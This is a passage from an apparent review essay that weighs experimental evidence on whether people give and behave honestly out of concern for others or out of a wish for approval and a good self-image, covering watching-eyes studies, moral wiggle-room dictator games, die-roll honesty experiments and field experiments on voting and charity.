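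The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the spread that Bradley and colleagues report suggests observation has no effect, or makes people less helpful, in about a fifth of settings. Observation had its strongest effects under the conditions on the left of this table.

| Larger effect | *r* | Smaller effect | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An onlooker whose only role is to watch | 0.352 | No actual observer, only a cue of being watched | 0.100 |
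| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | A single decision | 0.106 |
| Group games, such as the public goods game | 0.251 | Bargaining games, such as the dictator game | 0.119 |
| Others can respond to the choice later in the experiment | 0.248 | Others can't respond | 0.119 |
| Laboratory | 0.170 | Outside the laboratory | 0.077 |

These conditions overlap, since many group games are also repeated. When Bradley and colleagues analyzed them together, only repetition still had a statistically significant effect.

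When a game is repeated or other players can respond later, a good reputation is profitable even for a player who wants only money. The larger effects in such games are therefore poor evidence that people want approval. The figure of 0.119, for choices that nobody can respond to, is closer to a measure of the desire for approval for its own sake.

The result for onlookers is better evidence for the approval theory. Onlookers can't do anything in the game, yet they had more than twice the effect of fellow players, whose *r* was 0.154. Based on models of reputation, Bradley and colleagues had expected fellow players to have the strongest effect because they can repay kindness. In one experiment, the onlookers stood directly behind people playing a public goods game. Most people would find that uncomfortable even if the onlooker had no power over them. Bradley and colleagues mention another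 possible explanation, that participants wondered what would happen if they met the onlooker outside the laboratory. Only 12 of the studies used onlookers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The meta-analysis also bears on the dispute about the double-blind procedure. If people normally give largely to please the experimenter, observation should have a much larger effect in studies that hide choices from the experimenter, because those studies compare public choices with truly private ones. The effect was larger in the 18 double-blind studies (0.178, against 0.130 in the 106 others), but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. The experimenter probably matters less than Hoffman and colleagues' results suggested.

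### The rise and decline of the watching-eyes effect

If people respond to observers automatically, they may do so even when they know nobody is there. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, tested this with an anonymous economic game in which some participants saw stylized eyes. The eyes made people more generous. Nettle et al. (2013) considered this result important because the images were not realistic and contradicted what the experimenters had told participants about their anonymity. The result suggested that the mind has a mechanism that reacts to anything resembling a gaze.

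This would weaken the case for moral motives, because someone who gave in secret might be reacting to a false sense of being watched.

The best-known test took place in a university coffee room, where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported in 2006 that people paid substantially more when a picture of eyes hung on the wall than when a picture of flowers did. Later studies, some by Bateson and Nettle, reported that pictures of eyes reduced littering and bicycle theft and increased voter turnout.

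Later experiments failed to find that images of eyes increase giving. In *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, Raihani and Bshary (2012) ran a large dictator game with online workers, who gave more when they saw flowers than when they saw eyes. Eyes did not increase giving compared with the control images. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports a similar failure with gifts to charity.

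Stefanie Northover and her colleagues found no significant effect of eyes or similar cues on giving in two meta-analyses, which she summarized for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One covered how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants), and the other covered whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 participants).

Northover also lists the conditions under which individual studies found an effect. In one study eyes influenced men but not women, and in another they influenced only people who were not angry. Some researchers found that eyes worked only when few people were nearby, and others found that they worked when many were. Few of these conditions have appeared in more than one study. Researchers who look for an effect in enough subgroups will usually find one by chance, so one would expect a list like this even if eyes did nothing. The meta-analyses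 didn't test the conditions, however, so some may be real.

Northover, Pedersen and colleagues also ran four experiments and found no evidence that such cues affect moral judgments, people's ratings of their own good qualities, or religiosity. Bradley and colleagues' figure of 0.100 for cues of being watched does not necessarily contradict these results, because their category also includes manipulations without eyes, such as sentence-completion tasks that put people in a public or private frame of mind.

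Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, defends the coffee-room result. He argues that pictures of eyes might improve behavior when people don't know they are in an experiment, few real people are around, and most people wouldn't otherwise behave well. Laboratory games usually meet none of these conditions. Their participants know that an experimenter is studying them, and many are already generous, which leaves little room for a picture to increase their generosity. Nettle accepts that the effect has proved unreliable in laboratory games, but knew of no failed attempt to repeat the coffee-room study under similar conditions.

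It is fair to object to using laboratory failures against the coffee-room result, but some field studies also found no effect. *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018) reports one such study. Other researchers have reported a failure with newspapers sold on an honor system, which closely resembles a coffee-room honesty box. Koornneef and colleagues also suggest that where eyes do work in the laboratory, people may take them as a sign of what the experimenter expects.

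Images of eyes may be better at discouraging bad behavior than at encouraging good behavior. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, found that the images reduced antisocial behavior by 35%. A person who sees eyes above a bicycle rack might think of getting caught, so this result is stronger evidence of fear of punishment than of a wish for approval.

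### An experiment in which a real audience made no difference

Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, tested images of eyes and real observers in the same experiment. They preregistered it, publishing their predictions and planned analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose whichever comparison gave a good result. Each of 355 Canadian students divided $10 with another student. Some saw a blank computer background and others saw one with eyes, and the researchers truthfully told both groups that their choices were anonymous. A third group wore lanyards with large participant numbers and knew that a whiteboard would later display each number beside that person's choice.

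Neither the eyes nor the whiteboard had a statistically significant effect on how much students gave. Across all three groups, students gave $4.06 on average, and more than half gave $5.

The failure of the whiteboard is more surprising than the failure of the eyes, but it has several possible explanations. Most students gave half even in private, and few people give more than half, so an audience could have changed the behavior of only a minority. About 62% gave at least half in public, compared with about 54% of the two private groups combined. That gap could be due to chance or to a small real effect like the one Bradley and colleagues found. The audience also wasn't very intimidating, since students in the public group rated their sense that someone was watching how much they gave at only 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 7.

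Students' choices on a questionnaire at the start of the term predicted their generosity better. They had picked among imaginary divisions of points, such as 500 each or 550 for themselves and 300 for someone else. Students who consistently preferred equal divisions later gave $4.33 on average, and those who consistently maximized their own points gave $3.29. Rotella and colleagues had expected an audience to influence only the more selfish students, who gave $3.62 in public and $3.09 in private. The analysis included only 71 such students, so this difference could also be due to chance.

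The questionnaire result suggests that people differ in a lasting disposition to share, but it doesn't identify the motive. Some students may care more about fairness and others about seeing themselves as fair.

### Whether an audience makes people kinder later

Approval could also train people to help. A person who helps in front of others might come to think of themselves as helpful and keep helping in private. Hofmeier and Strang trace this idea to Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by practicing virtuous acts, and they tested it in two experiments.

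In one experiment, 203 participants could earn up to €2.90 for charity by counting zeros in tables of digits, and they could stop and leave at any time. Half worked unobserved. The other half had an observer following their work on a screen and had to report their result to the observer in person. Everyone could then secretly donate from their €5 payment. In the other experiment, 77 participants earned money for charity by pressing two keys in alternation for five minutes. Some knew they would have to announce their first name and their total to the whole room. Everyone then repeated the task anonymously.

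| Experiment | First gift, observed | First gift, unobserved | Later secret gift, after being observed | Later secret gift, never observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting zeros | €2.18 | €2.00 | €1.30 | €1.03 |
| Pressing keys | €2.12 | €2.10 | €2.13 | €2.03 |

Being observed slightly increased the first gift in the counting experiment, but the evidence was weak. Observation made almost no difference in the key-pressing experiment. In both experiments, people who had worked in front of an audience later gave a little more in secret, but neither difference was statistically significant.

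Hofmeier and Strang had modeled the key-pressing task on a 2009 experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which participants averaged 822 key pairs in public but only 548 in private. In the new experiment, participants averaged 837 in public and 876 in private. An effect as large as the original one would have been easy to detect with 77 people. However, the new private group worked about as hard as the original public group had, which left little room for an audience to increase effort.

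Neither experiment is a good test of whether approval shapes character. Years of a parent's praise might shape it even if half an hour with one observer can't. The audience also hardly changed the first gift, so it gave participants little extra practice in being generous. At most, the results suggest that being watched once doesn't have a large effect on what people do in secret soon afterwards.

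### Signaling with nobody there

People might also follow habits that suit a life in which others are usually watching. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, propose that it is often better not to work out whether one's reputation is at stake, because checking takes effort and people distrust those who seem to calculate. The agents in Delton and colleagues' model estimate whether they will meet a partner again and allow for error, whereas Jordan and Rand suggest that people often skip the estimate and act as if their reputation were at stake.

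Jordan and Rand tested whether people react to selfishness partly to protect their reputation. Punishing a selfish person can show that the punisher is trustworthy, but sharing money shows this more clearly. If someone has just had a chance to share, punishment therefore reveals little more about them, whether or not they shared. So if reputation matters, people should punish more when they have had no chance to share. Jordan and Rand predicted the same pattern in anonymous experiments, where punishment can't improve anyone's reputation.

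They give the example of an office collection for homeless people that you miss because of a meeting. Later, on the street, you see a stranger insult a homeless person. Nobody from work is there, but you might feel more outraged than if you had been able to donate, because you haven't yet shown that you care.

As predicted, people in anonymous experiments with a total of 8,440 participants reported more outrage at someone's selfishness when they had no opportunity to share money with another person. In anonymous experiments with a total of 6,076 participants, people without that opportunity were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness. The opportunity to share had a stronger effect on the punishment decisions of people who deliberated less, but only when the choice was anonymous. This makes sense if people who deliberate more notice that nobody is watching and adjust their decisions.

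A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that people who have just refused to share may feel hypocritical when they condemn selfishness, or may sympathize with the selfish person. If this were the whole explanation, the opportunity to share would reduce punishment only among people who refused to share. Jordan and Rand found some evidence that the reduction was not limited to them.

These experiments weaken secret good deeds as evidence against the approval theory, because a person who wants approval might do them out of habit. But the opportunity to share affected only how strongly people reacted, so the experiments don't show that people would have felt no outrage without a concern for reputation. The experiments also concern punishment, and habits of giving may work differently.

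### Interpreting a gift that nobody sees

A person who gives in secret may doubt that the secret will last. Some of Rotella and colleagues' participants did feel watched: students in the anonymous group shown no images of eyes rated their sense of being watched at 2.74 out of 7, where complete confidence in their privacy would have been a 1. But how watched the students felt was unrelated to how much they gave. If doubt were the main reason for giving, those who felt least watched should have given least. Raihani and Bshary's online workers, who never met an experimenter and had better reason to feel anonymous, also gave about as much as people in earlier studies. Doubt therefore probably explains only a small part of secret giving, unless people have suspicions that they can't report.

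Habit is harder to rule out. In Hofmeier and Strang's key-pressing task, the payment to the charity fell as people continued, and each pair of key presses after the 700th earned only a hundredth of a cent. The private group averaged 876 pairs in the first round, so a typical participant's last 176 pairs earned less than 2 cents in total. Participants may have continued because they wanted to do the task well or because they had nothing else to do for five minutes. The amount someone raises in an experiment like this is a poor measure of how much they care about the charity.

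Other experiments have tested whether secret helping depends on feelings for the person in need. In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues had participants read about a lonely young woman, then gave them a chance to spend time with her. Even when participants could refuse without anyone knowing, those who felt more empathy for her offered more help. A wish to avoid disapproval can't easily explain this, and neither can a general habit of agreeing to requests, because people with little empathy would have the same habit. The helpers might still have wanted to relieve their own distress, like the rescuer in Mandeville's example.

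Self-image remains a possible motive in all of these experiments. Caviola and Faulmüller argue that people mainly pursue their own interests as long as they can appear fair to others "and even themselves", a pattern they call moral hypocrisy. They think the experiments on secrecy invalidate the view that people care about others' well-being. That conclusion goes too far, because the mixed goal would also make giving fall when observers leave. But secrecy alone can't separate concern for the recipient from self-image. Researchers also have to give people a way to keep the money without feeling greedy, for example by letting them avoid finding out what their choice will cost someone else.

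## Laboratory experiments that offer an excuse for selfishness

Researchers have taken games in which most people share money generously with a stranger and added an excuse for keeping it. An excuse leaves the stranger just as poor, so it shouldn't sway someone who wants the stranger to have a fair share. But it lets someone who wants to look or feel fair keep the money without seeming greedy. If people give less when they have an excuse, some of their earlier generosity came from a concern with appearing fair, to others or to themselves.

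### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% of dictators chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more.

In another version, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but the recipient's payments depended on chance. They were equally likely to be the same as before or to be reversed, with A paying the recipient $5 and B paying $1. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. About 44% never clicked, and 86% of those chose A. Of the dictators who clicked and found that the payments were the same as before, only 25% chose A. Overall, 37% of the dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's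 made the fair choice, half the percentage in the earlier version, where every dictator knew the recipient's payments.

This result is hard to explain if dictators care only about who ends up with what. A dictator who doesn't look might as well choose A, because the recipient's average payment is $3 either way. A dictator who looks and then chooses whatever gives the recipient $5 earns $5.50 on average, 50 cents less than by choosing A blindly, while the recipient gets $2 more on average. The recipient therefore gains $4 for every dollar the dictator gives up, the same rate that 74% of dictators accepted in the original game.

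About 42% of dictators looked and were willing to pay for fairness (75% of the 56% who looked). If the two groups of participants were similar, roughly a third of people use the excuse, meaning they are fair when they have to know the consequences but avoid finding out when they can.

Sharing responsibility also works as an excuse. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which Alice and Bob both decide, and a third person, Cindy, gets the unfair payment only if both choose selfishly. Alice's choice matters only if Bob chooses selfishly, and then she faces the same trade-off as a lone dictator. Even so, people were much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone.

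### How well the result holds up

Some dictators might have skipped the button because clicking was a nuisance, or because doing nothing feels less blameworthy than acting. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both possibilities. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, marked "reveal" and "do not reveal", so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experiment was also double-blind. About 53% still chose ignorance, and all of them then took the selfish option. The sample was only 54 students, half of them recipients.

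The meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When participants could choose whether to get this information, altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. Ignorance therefore does serve as an excuse, but its average effect is less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

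A later review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), covered only studies that used Dana, Weber and Kuang's game. Across 14 of them, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original rate, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. Some researchers found no effect among Norwegian participants or when the recipient was a charity.

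Fewer people stay ignorant when they must choose between looking and not looking, and fewer still when they see the information unless they decline it. This may be because ignorance is a better excuse when it doesn't look deliberate. Some participants may also not have been paying attention, which Grossman and Hua think could explain a sizable share of the ignorance. Inattention can't explain all of it, because participants readily click to see the information when ignorance wouldn't excuse a selfish choice.

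Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele found further evidence against inattention as the explanation. Many of their participants looked at the other person's payment only after making their decision, so they were curious about it once it could no longer oblige them to do anything. Some participants paid to remain ignorant of it.

Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggested a more charitable explanation, that some people sincerely believe they must make sacrifices only when they know someone will benefit. If so, these people follow a moral rule, although a convenient one. This explanation fits people who choose A without looking, but doesn't explain why they think not looking is acceptable. As Spiekermann argues, people have an obligation to find out how their actions affect others when doing so is easy.

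### Paying to leave quietly

In the experiments on ignorance, the recipient always knows that somebody made a choice. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators hide even that. Each dictator first decided how to divide $10. Then, before the recipient heard about the game, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to leave it. If the dictator accepted, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been money to share.

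A selfish dictator should refuse to leave for $9, because staying and keeping all $10 is better. A dictator who cares about the recipient should also refuse, because staying allows them to keep $9 and give the recipient $1. But 11 of 40 dictators left in the first study, and 9 of 21 left in a repeat of it. Across both studies, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something took the $9 instead.

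The experimenters then tested whether these dictators were avoiding the recipient's opinion or a difficult decision. In a private version of the game, the recipient would get any gift with a note calling it an extra payment for taking part, and would never learn that a dictator had sent it. Leaving early could no longer protect the dictator's image, and only 1 of 24 dictators left. If people had left to escape the decision, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to accept the offer, they should have left the private game too.

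Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for dictators who want to meet the recipient's expectations:

*U* = *X* − *m* − α|*μ* − *m*|

*X* is the money available, *m* is the gift, *μ* is the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and α measures how much the dictator dislikes giving less than that. Suppose *X* is $10 and *μ* is $5. Giving nothing is worth 10 − 5α, giving $5 is worth 5, and leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. If they had to play, a dictator with an α of 0.5 would give nothing, for a value of 7.5, and one with an α of 2 would give $5, but both would prefer to leave.

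The formula explains why both generous and selfish dictators left. It also implies that anyone who gives $5 only to meet expectations should leave, but 26 of the 43 dictators who had planned a gift stayed and gave it. Some may have cared about the recipient, and others may have felt bound by their earlier decision.

An anonymous dictator may still care what the recipient thinks. Dana and colleagues distinguish between anonymity and the invisibility of Gyges. Anonymity protects the dictator's personal reputation, but the dictator knows that the recipient may disapprove of the act and think badly of "whoever did this". The $9 exit provides invisibility by ensuring that the recipient has nobody to think badly of.

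They also cite a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner in which a caller with an accent suggesting that he was African American phoned white Americans, apparently by mistake. He said he had used his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. (The next section covers people who avoid fundraisers.)

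### A model of wanting to be thought fair

A desire to look fair can also explain why so many dictators give exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, present a model in which dictators care about money, fairness and their image. A dictator who gives away a share *x* of the money has a total payoff of

*F*(1 − *x*, *m*) + *t* × *G*(*x* − ½).

Here *t* is how much the dictator cares about fairness, which only the dictator knows. The dictator's image, *m*, is the audience's estimate of *t*. *F* increases with both the share the dictator keeps and the image. *G* is highest at an equal split and falls smoothly on either side.

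If dictators didn't care about their image, nobody in this model would give exactly half. Suppose a dictator has $20, and an unequal split bothers them as much as losing *t* × (10 − gift)² dollars. A dictator with a *t* of 0.1 would give $5. One with a *t* of 1 would give $9.50, and even one with a *t* of 10 would give only $9.95, because keeping the last few cents makes the split hardly any less fair. Rounding to whole dollars would produce some equal splits, but also many gifts of $8 and $9, whereas experiments often find few gifts just below half.

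Concern for image changes this. If many fair-minded people give exactly half, the audience thinks well of anyone who does. A dictator who gives $9 instead of $10 gains a dollar but looks less fair than everyone who gave half, so anyone who is going to be unfair might as well keep much more. Giving more than half doesn't improve a dictator's image either, because a fair-minded person would dislike that unequal split too.

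Andreoni and Bernheim prove that the cluster at half appears only if the population includes people who care enough about fairness. As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, image depends on some people having the motive that others want to display.

### When chance can take the blame

The model also predicts what dictators will do if chance sometimes makes the choice for them. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each pair divided $20, and at the end everyone in the room saw who had been a dictator and what each recipient got. With a certain probability, chance rather than the dictator set the division, and the audience couldn't tell when it had. In one condition, chance gave the recipient $1 or $19 with equal probability.

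The table shows what dictators in that condition gave when they made the choice themselves.

| Gift | Chance never decides | Chance decides 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

Almost nobody gave $1 when the audience would know the dictator was responsible, but nearly half did when chance often produced the same result. If a recipient in the right-hand column gets $1, the odds are roughly three to one that chance was responsible, because chance produces this result in 37.5% of pairs and dictators in about 12%. In the other condition, where chance gave $0 or $20, dictators used chance as cover for giving $0, and nobody gave $1 at any probability.

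This is some of the clearest evidence that people want others to think well of them. Dictators chose only after learning that their choice would count, so they couldn't blame chance in their own minds and could use it only to mislead the audience. Concern for self-image or for the recipient can't explain why a gift of $1 became popular only where chance could also produce it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much image matters in ordinary life, since Andreoni and Bernheim announced the outcomes publicly to strengthen its effect. The 34% who still gave half may also have cared about their image, because chance never produced an equal split and the audience therefore gave full credit to any dictator who chose one.

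In a larger experiment that Spiekermann describes, fewer people hid their selfishness. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 readers of a German newspaper decide how to divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a recipient. When recipients would not learn which sum was being divided, 7.6% of those with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which could pass for an equal split of €1,000. When recipients would learn the sum, 2.6% gave that amount. About 5% of those with €3,000 therefore seem to have given €500 to appear fair.

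### Lying when nobody can check

Die-roll experiments test honesty in a similar way. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays that amount. Nobody can prove that a particular person lied, but researchers can detect lying in a group, because an honest group would report each number about equally often.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 such experiments, some using coins instead of dice, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. People gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If a die pays $1 per dot, a group averages $3.50 when everyone is honest and $6 when everyone reports a six. The typical group would average about $4.10.

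Some of this restraint could come from wanting to look honest. Suppose a fifth of the people who roll less than a six claim a six. Half of all reported sixes would then be lies, so anyone who reports a six looks suspicious, even if they rolled one. A person who wants both money and a reputation for honesty might report a four or a five instead.

However, people who cared only about money and image would have no reason to care what they actually rolled, since nobody else sees it. They would choose whichever report offered the best combination of the two. Abeler and colleagues compared many possible explanations with the combined data and with new experiments. They concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest, and that neither of these motives alone explains the results.

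Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Their participants got a random number and earned more for reporting a higher one. In one version the experimenters could later check the true number, and in another only the participant knew it. Most liars claimed the highest number, but some claimed a number between that and their own. These partial lies were more common when the experimenters couldn't check, and when the highest number was rare, which made claiming it less believable.

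A partial lie can protect a person's image only if the listener doesn't know the truth. If people told partial lies mainly to feel less dishonest, they should have told them just as often when the experimenters could check. The difference between the versions is therefore good evidence that people cared about their social image. But some people told the truth even when nobody could check, which is evidence of either a dislike of lying or a wish to think of themselves as honest.

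Researchers still disagree about when people lie. *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, describes the findings as partly unclear and even contradictory. It covers 565 experiments, including other tests of dishonesty.

### Excuses that people accept from themselves

Some excuses seem to work even when they hide nothing from anyone else. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked participants to decide which of two tasks they would do and which another person would do. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The other person would believe that the assignment was random. The experimenters provided a coin and said that most people thought flipping it was a fair way to decide.

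About half of the participants flipped the coin. Roughly nine in ten of those who flipped it gave themselves the better task, about the same share as among those who didn't. If ten people flip a coin and obey it, the chance that nine or more of them win is about 1%, so many participants must have ignored the result or flipped again. Labeling the sides of the coin, so that nobody could decide afterwards what heads meant, did not remove the bias.

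These participants had little reason to flip the coin to impress anyone, since they were alone and could have claimed to have flipped it without doing so. Flipping it let them feel that they had used a fair method. In a later experiment, participants sat in front of a mirror, and about half of those who flipped the coin gave the better task to the other person, as expected with a fair coin. A mirror adds no audience, but it may make the gap between people's standards and their behavior harder to ignore. The groups in these studies were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

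Batson called this pattern moral hypocrisy, a term Caviola and Faulmüller also apply to dictator games. Moral hypocrisy requires people to have moral standards, because otherwise they would have no reason to use the coin.

People can also adjust their standards to suit themselves. In an experiment by James Konow that Spiekermann describes, dictators and recipients each prepared ten letters for mailing. The dictators earned a credit of 55 to 75 cents per letter and the recipients 25 to 45 cents, and everyone knew the difference was arbitrary. The dictators then divided the combined earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, they divided money between two other people who had earned the same credits as the first pair. They had nothing to gain this time, but many still gave more to the person with the higher credit. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally.

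Many of these dictators had apparently persuaded themselves that higher credits deserved higher pay. Konow found that 39% showed this bias, after excluding people whose choices didn't fit the theory. Some may instead have sympathized with the person in their own position, or wanted to look consistent to the experimenter.

Willful ignorance could protect both a dictator's social image and their self-image. Recipients blame a dictator less for harm the dictator didn't know about, and they usually can't tell whether the dictator looked. But Vu and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits people looking for excuses to keep a positive view of themselves. That explanation has to account for how people can accept an excuse they chose deliberately. In Grossman and van der Weele's model, they can because looking and then taking the extra dollar would prove to them that they are selfish, while not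 looking is weaker evidence and leaves some doubt.

### Generosity that no audience can explain

The private version of the quiet-exit game is also evidence against the approval-only goal. Although recipients would never know that anyone had given them a gift, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the experimenters could see each gift, so some dictators may have given to impress them.

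Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether dictators in double-blind games give because they worry about what the recipient will think. They compared a double-blind game with a version in which recipients did not know where the money came from or even that they were part of an experiment. If dictators were worried about the recipient's opinion, they should have given much less in the second version. Andreoni and Bernheim report that the difference was small. Nobody could approve or disapprove of the gifts in the second version, so only concern for the recipient, a sense of duty or self-image can readily explain them. Honest reports of low die rolls are harder to attribute to these motives, because reporting a low number also makes a person look honest.

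Offering people an excuse can help distinguish concern for self-image from the moral goal, because a person with the moral goal should refuse even a convincing excuse. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, most dictators refused the excuse and looked at how their choice would affect the other player. Of those who found a conflict, 75% gave up a dollar, though they might have done so for the experimenter's approval. In Larson and Capra's double-blind version, only 40% of those who looked and found a conflict chose fairly, but this was apparently just two people out of five. A large double-blind study of people who choose to look would be more informative.

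It still might not settle the question, because some people can feel fair only if they have checked what their choice will do. They will look, pay and tell the truth in private just as someone with the moral goal would. Their behavior would differ only if they had an excuse they found convincing, and researchers can't easily predict what that would be. Grossman and Hua mention a few people who avoid information for the opposite reason. These people expect that knowing the cost of helping would tempt them to refuse, so they help without finding out.

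## Field experiments and everyday conduct

In ordinary life, the opinions of neighbors and colleagues can help or hurt people for years, so being observed might affect behavior more than it does among strangers in a laboratory. Economists and political scientists have tested this by changing who would find out about acts such as voting or giving to charity. Most participants did not know they were in an experiment.

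### Telling the neighbors who voted

A single vote almost never decides an election, so people must have some other reason to vote. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested whether concern about what others will think is one such reason. Eleven days before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households. Another 99,999 households got no letter. Michigan keeps people's ballot choices secret but makes public whether they voted.

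| Letter | Turnout | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Reminder, and notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | 0.7 points |
| Reminder, and the household's own voting record, with an update to follow | 34.5% | 2.3 points |
| Reminder, and the neighbors' records as well, with an update to follow | 37.8% | 3.3 points |

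The last letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, about as much as a canvasser's visit and more than any mailing researchers had tested before. Many recipients disliked it enough to call and ask not to receive any more.

Concern about the neighbors' opinion explains only part of the 8.1 points. The reminder alone added 1.8. People also saw from their household's record that they had skipped elections, which could hurt their self-image, and the list of neighbors may have made voting seem more normal. Concern about the neighbors' opinion probably accounts for most of the last 3.3 points and possibly for some of the rest.

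Gerber and colleagues describe the decision with a formula. Slightly simplified, a person votes if

*pB* + *D* + απ > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the vote decides the election and *B* is what the person would gain if it did, so *pB* is practically zero. *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, α is how much the person cares whether others know that they voted, π is the chance that others will find out, and *C* is the time and effort that voting takes.

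Suppose Jordan has a *D* of 7, an α of 8 and a *C* of 10. If Jordan thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone will find out, voting is worth 9, less than *C*, so Jordan stays home. If a letter raises that chance to 50%, voting is worth 11 and Jordan votes. A neighbor with the same α and *C* but a *D* of 12 votes either way, and one with a *D* of 2 stays home either way. The experiment therefore measures how many people were already close to voting, not how much of a regular voter's motive is approval.

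In the full formula, publicity can weaken the sense of duty, much as payment can weaken the image value of a good deed in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Gerber and colleagues found no sign of this. The letters had about the same underlying effect on people who voted often and people who voted rarely, although past voting is only a rough measure of duty.

According to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, households that had received their neighbors' voting records were still more likely to vote in November 2006 and in two 2008 primaries, but not in the 2008 presidential election. They may have formed a habit of voting or thought that someone was still tracking whether they voted.

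### Names on a sign-up sheet

For *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) worked with a Californian electric utility that wanted to prevent blackouts. Residents who joined its program let the company turn down their air conditioning remotely when demand was dangerously high. They put up with some discomfort so that everyone's supply would be more reliable, which makes the program a real public goods game.

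Residents of 15 homeowners' associations could join by signing a sheet near their mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number. Others asked only for a code, which hid the person's identity from the neighbors but not from the company. Among the 1,408 residents, 8.8% of those whose sheets asked for names joined, compared with 3.0% of those whose sheets asked for codes. Offering $25 added only about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues calculate that the company would have had to pay $174 to match the effect of asking for names, assuming each extra dollar has the same effect.

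Using names instead of codes for sign-up had the most effect on people with a lasting stake in their neighbors' opinion. Among owners, 9.9% joined when sign-up was by name and 2.4% when it was by code, compared with 5.9% and 4.5% among renters. Names also had a clear effect in apartment buildings, where neighbors often meet, but little in separate houses. Owners and renters differ in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with people protecting their reputations.

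Another result is hard to explain by a moral goal. Leaflets for a further 1,005 residents did not mention the public benefit, and 6.1% of this group joined by code, twice the rate among residents who had read that joining would help others. Someone who wants to help should be more willing to join after learning that it helps. However, neighbors shared a sheet, so the experiment in effect compared a small number of sites, and differences between sites could have produced this result.

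Showing names on the sheets tripled participation, but the effect is not much larger than the small average in the meta-analysis by Bradley and colleagues, because 91% of residents still stayed out of the program. As correlations, the effect of names is about 0.12 and the effect of the strongest voting letter is about 0.09, compared with Bradley and colleagues' average of 0.077 for studies outside the laboratory.

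### Bags and baskets in church

Reputation should matter a great deal in a small church, where people sit beside the same acquaintances every week. *Anonymity in giving in a natural context* (Soetevent, 2005) describes a 29-week experiment in 30 Dutch Baptist churches. The churches normally used closed collection bags, but Soetevent had them replace the bags at random with open baskets, which let people see what their immediate neighbors gave and how much the basket already held.

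Most services had two collections. The first was always for the church, and baskets made no difference to the total. The second often went to an outside cause, such as Amnesty International or a leprosy fund. Baskets initially increased the second collection by about 10%, but the effect had practically disappeared after four or five months. Over the whole experiment, people gave an average of €0.77 to the second collection with bags and €0.81 with baskets.

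Soetevent suggests that members had an excuse for giving little to their own church, because most also supported it through bank payments that nobody else saw. Another possible explanation doesn't involve approval. People know what their own church needs but may know little about an outside charity, so a neighbor's large gift could persuade them that the charity is good.

Three churches also counted the coins. When they used baskets, the share of €2 coins rose by 15% to 31%, and the share of small change fell. One of them supplied figures only for the first collection, which showed the same shift. A churchgoer who gives a €1 coin instead of five 20-cent coins looks more generous without giving more, so some people probably cared about how their gifts looked even where the total stayed the same.

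Still, a person who wanted only the neighbors' approval could have dropped a single cent into a closed bag, and the average gift was far larger. Many churchgoers, however, believe that God sees what they give, so even with a closed bag they believe they are being observed.

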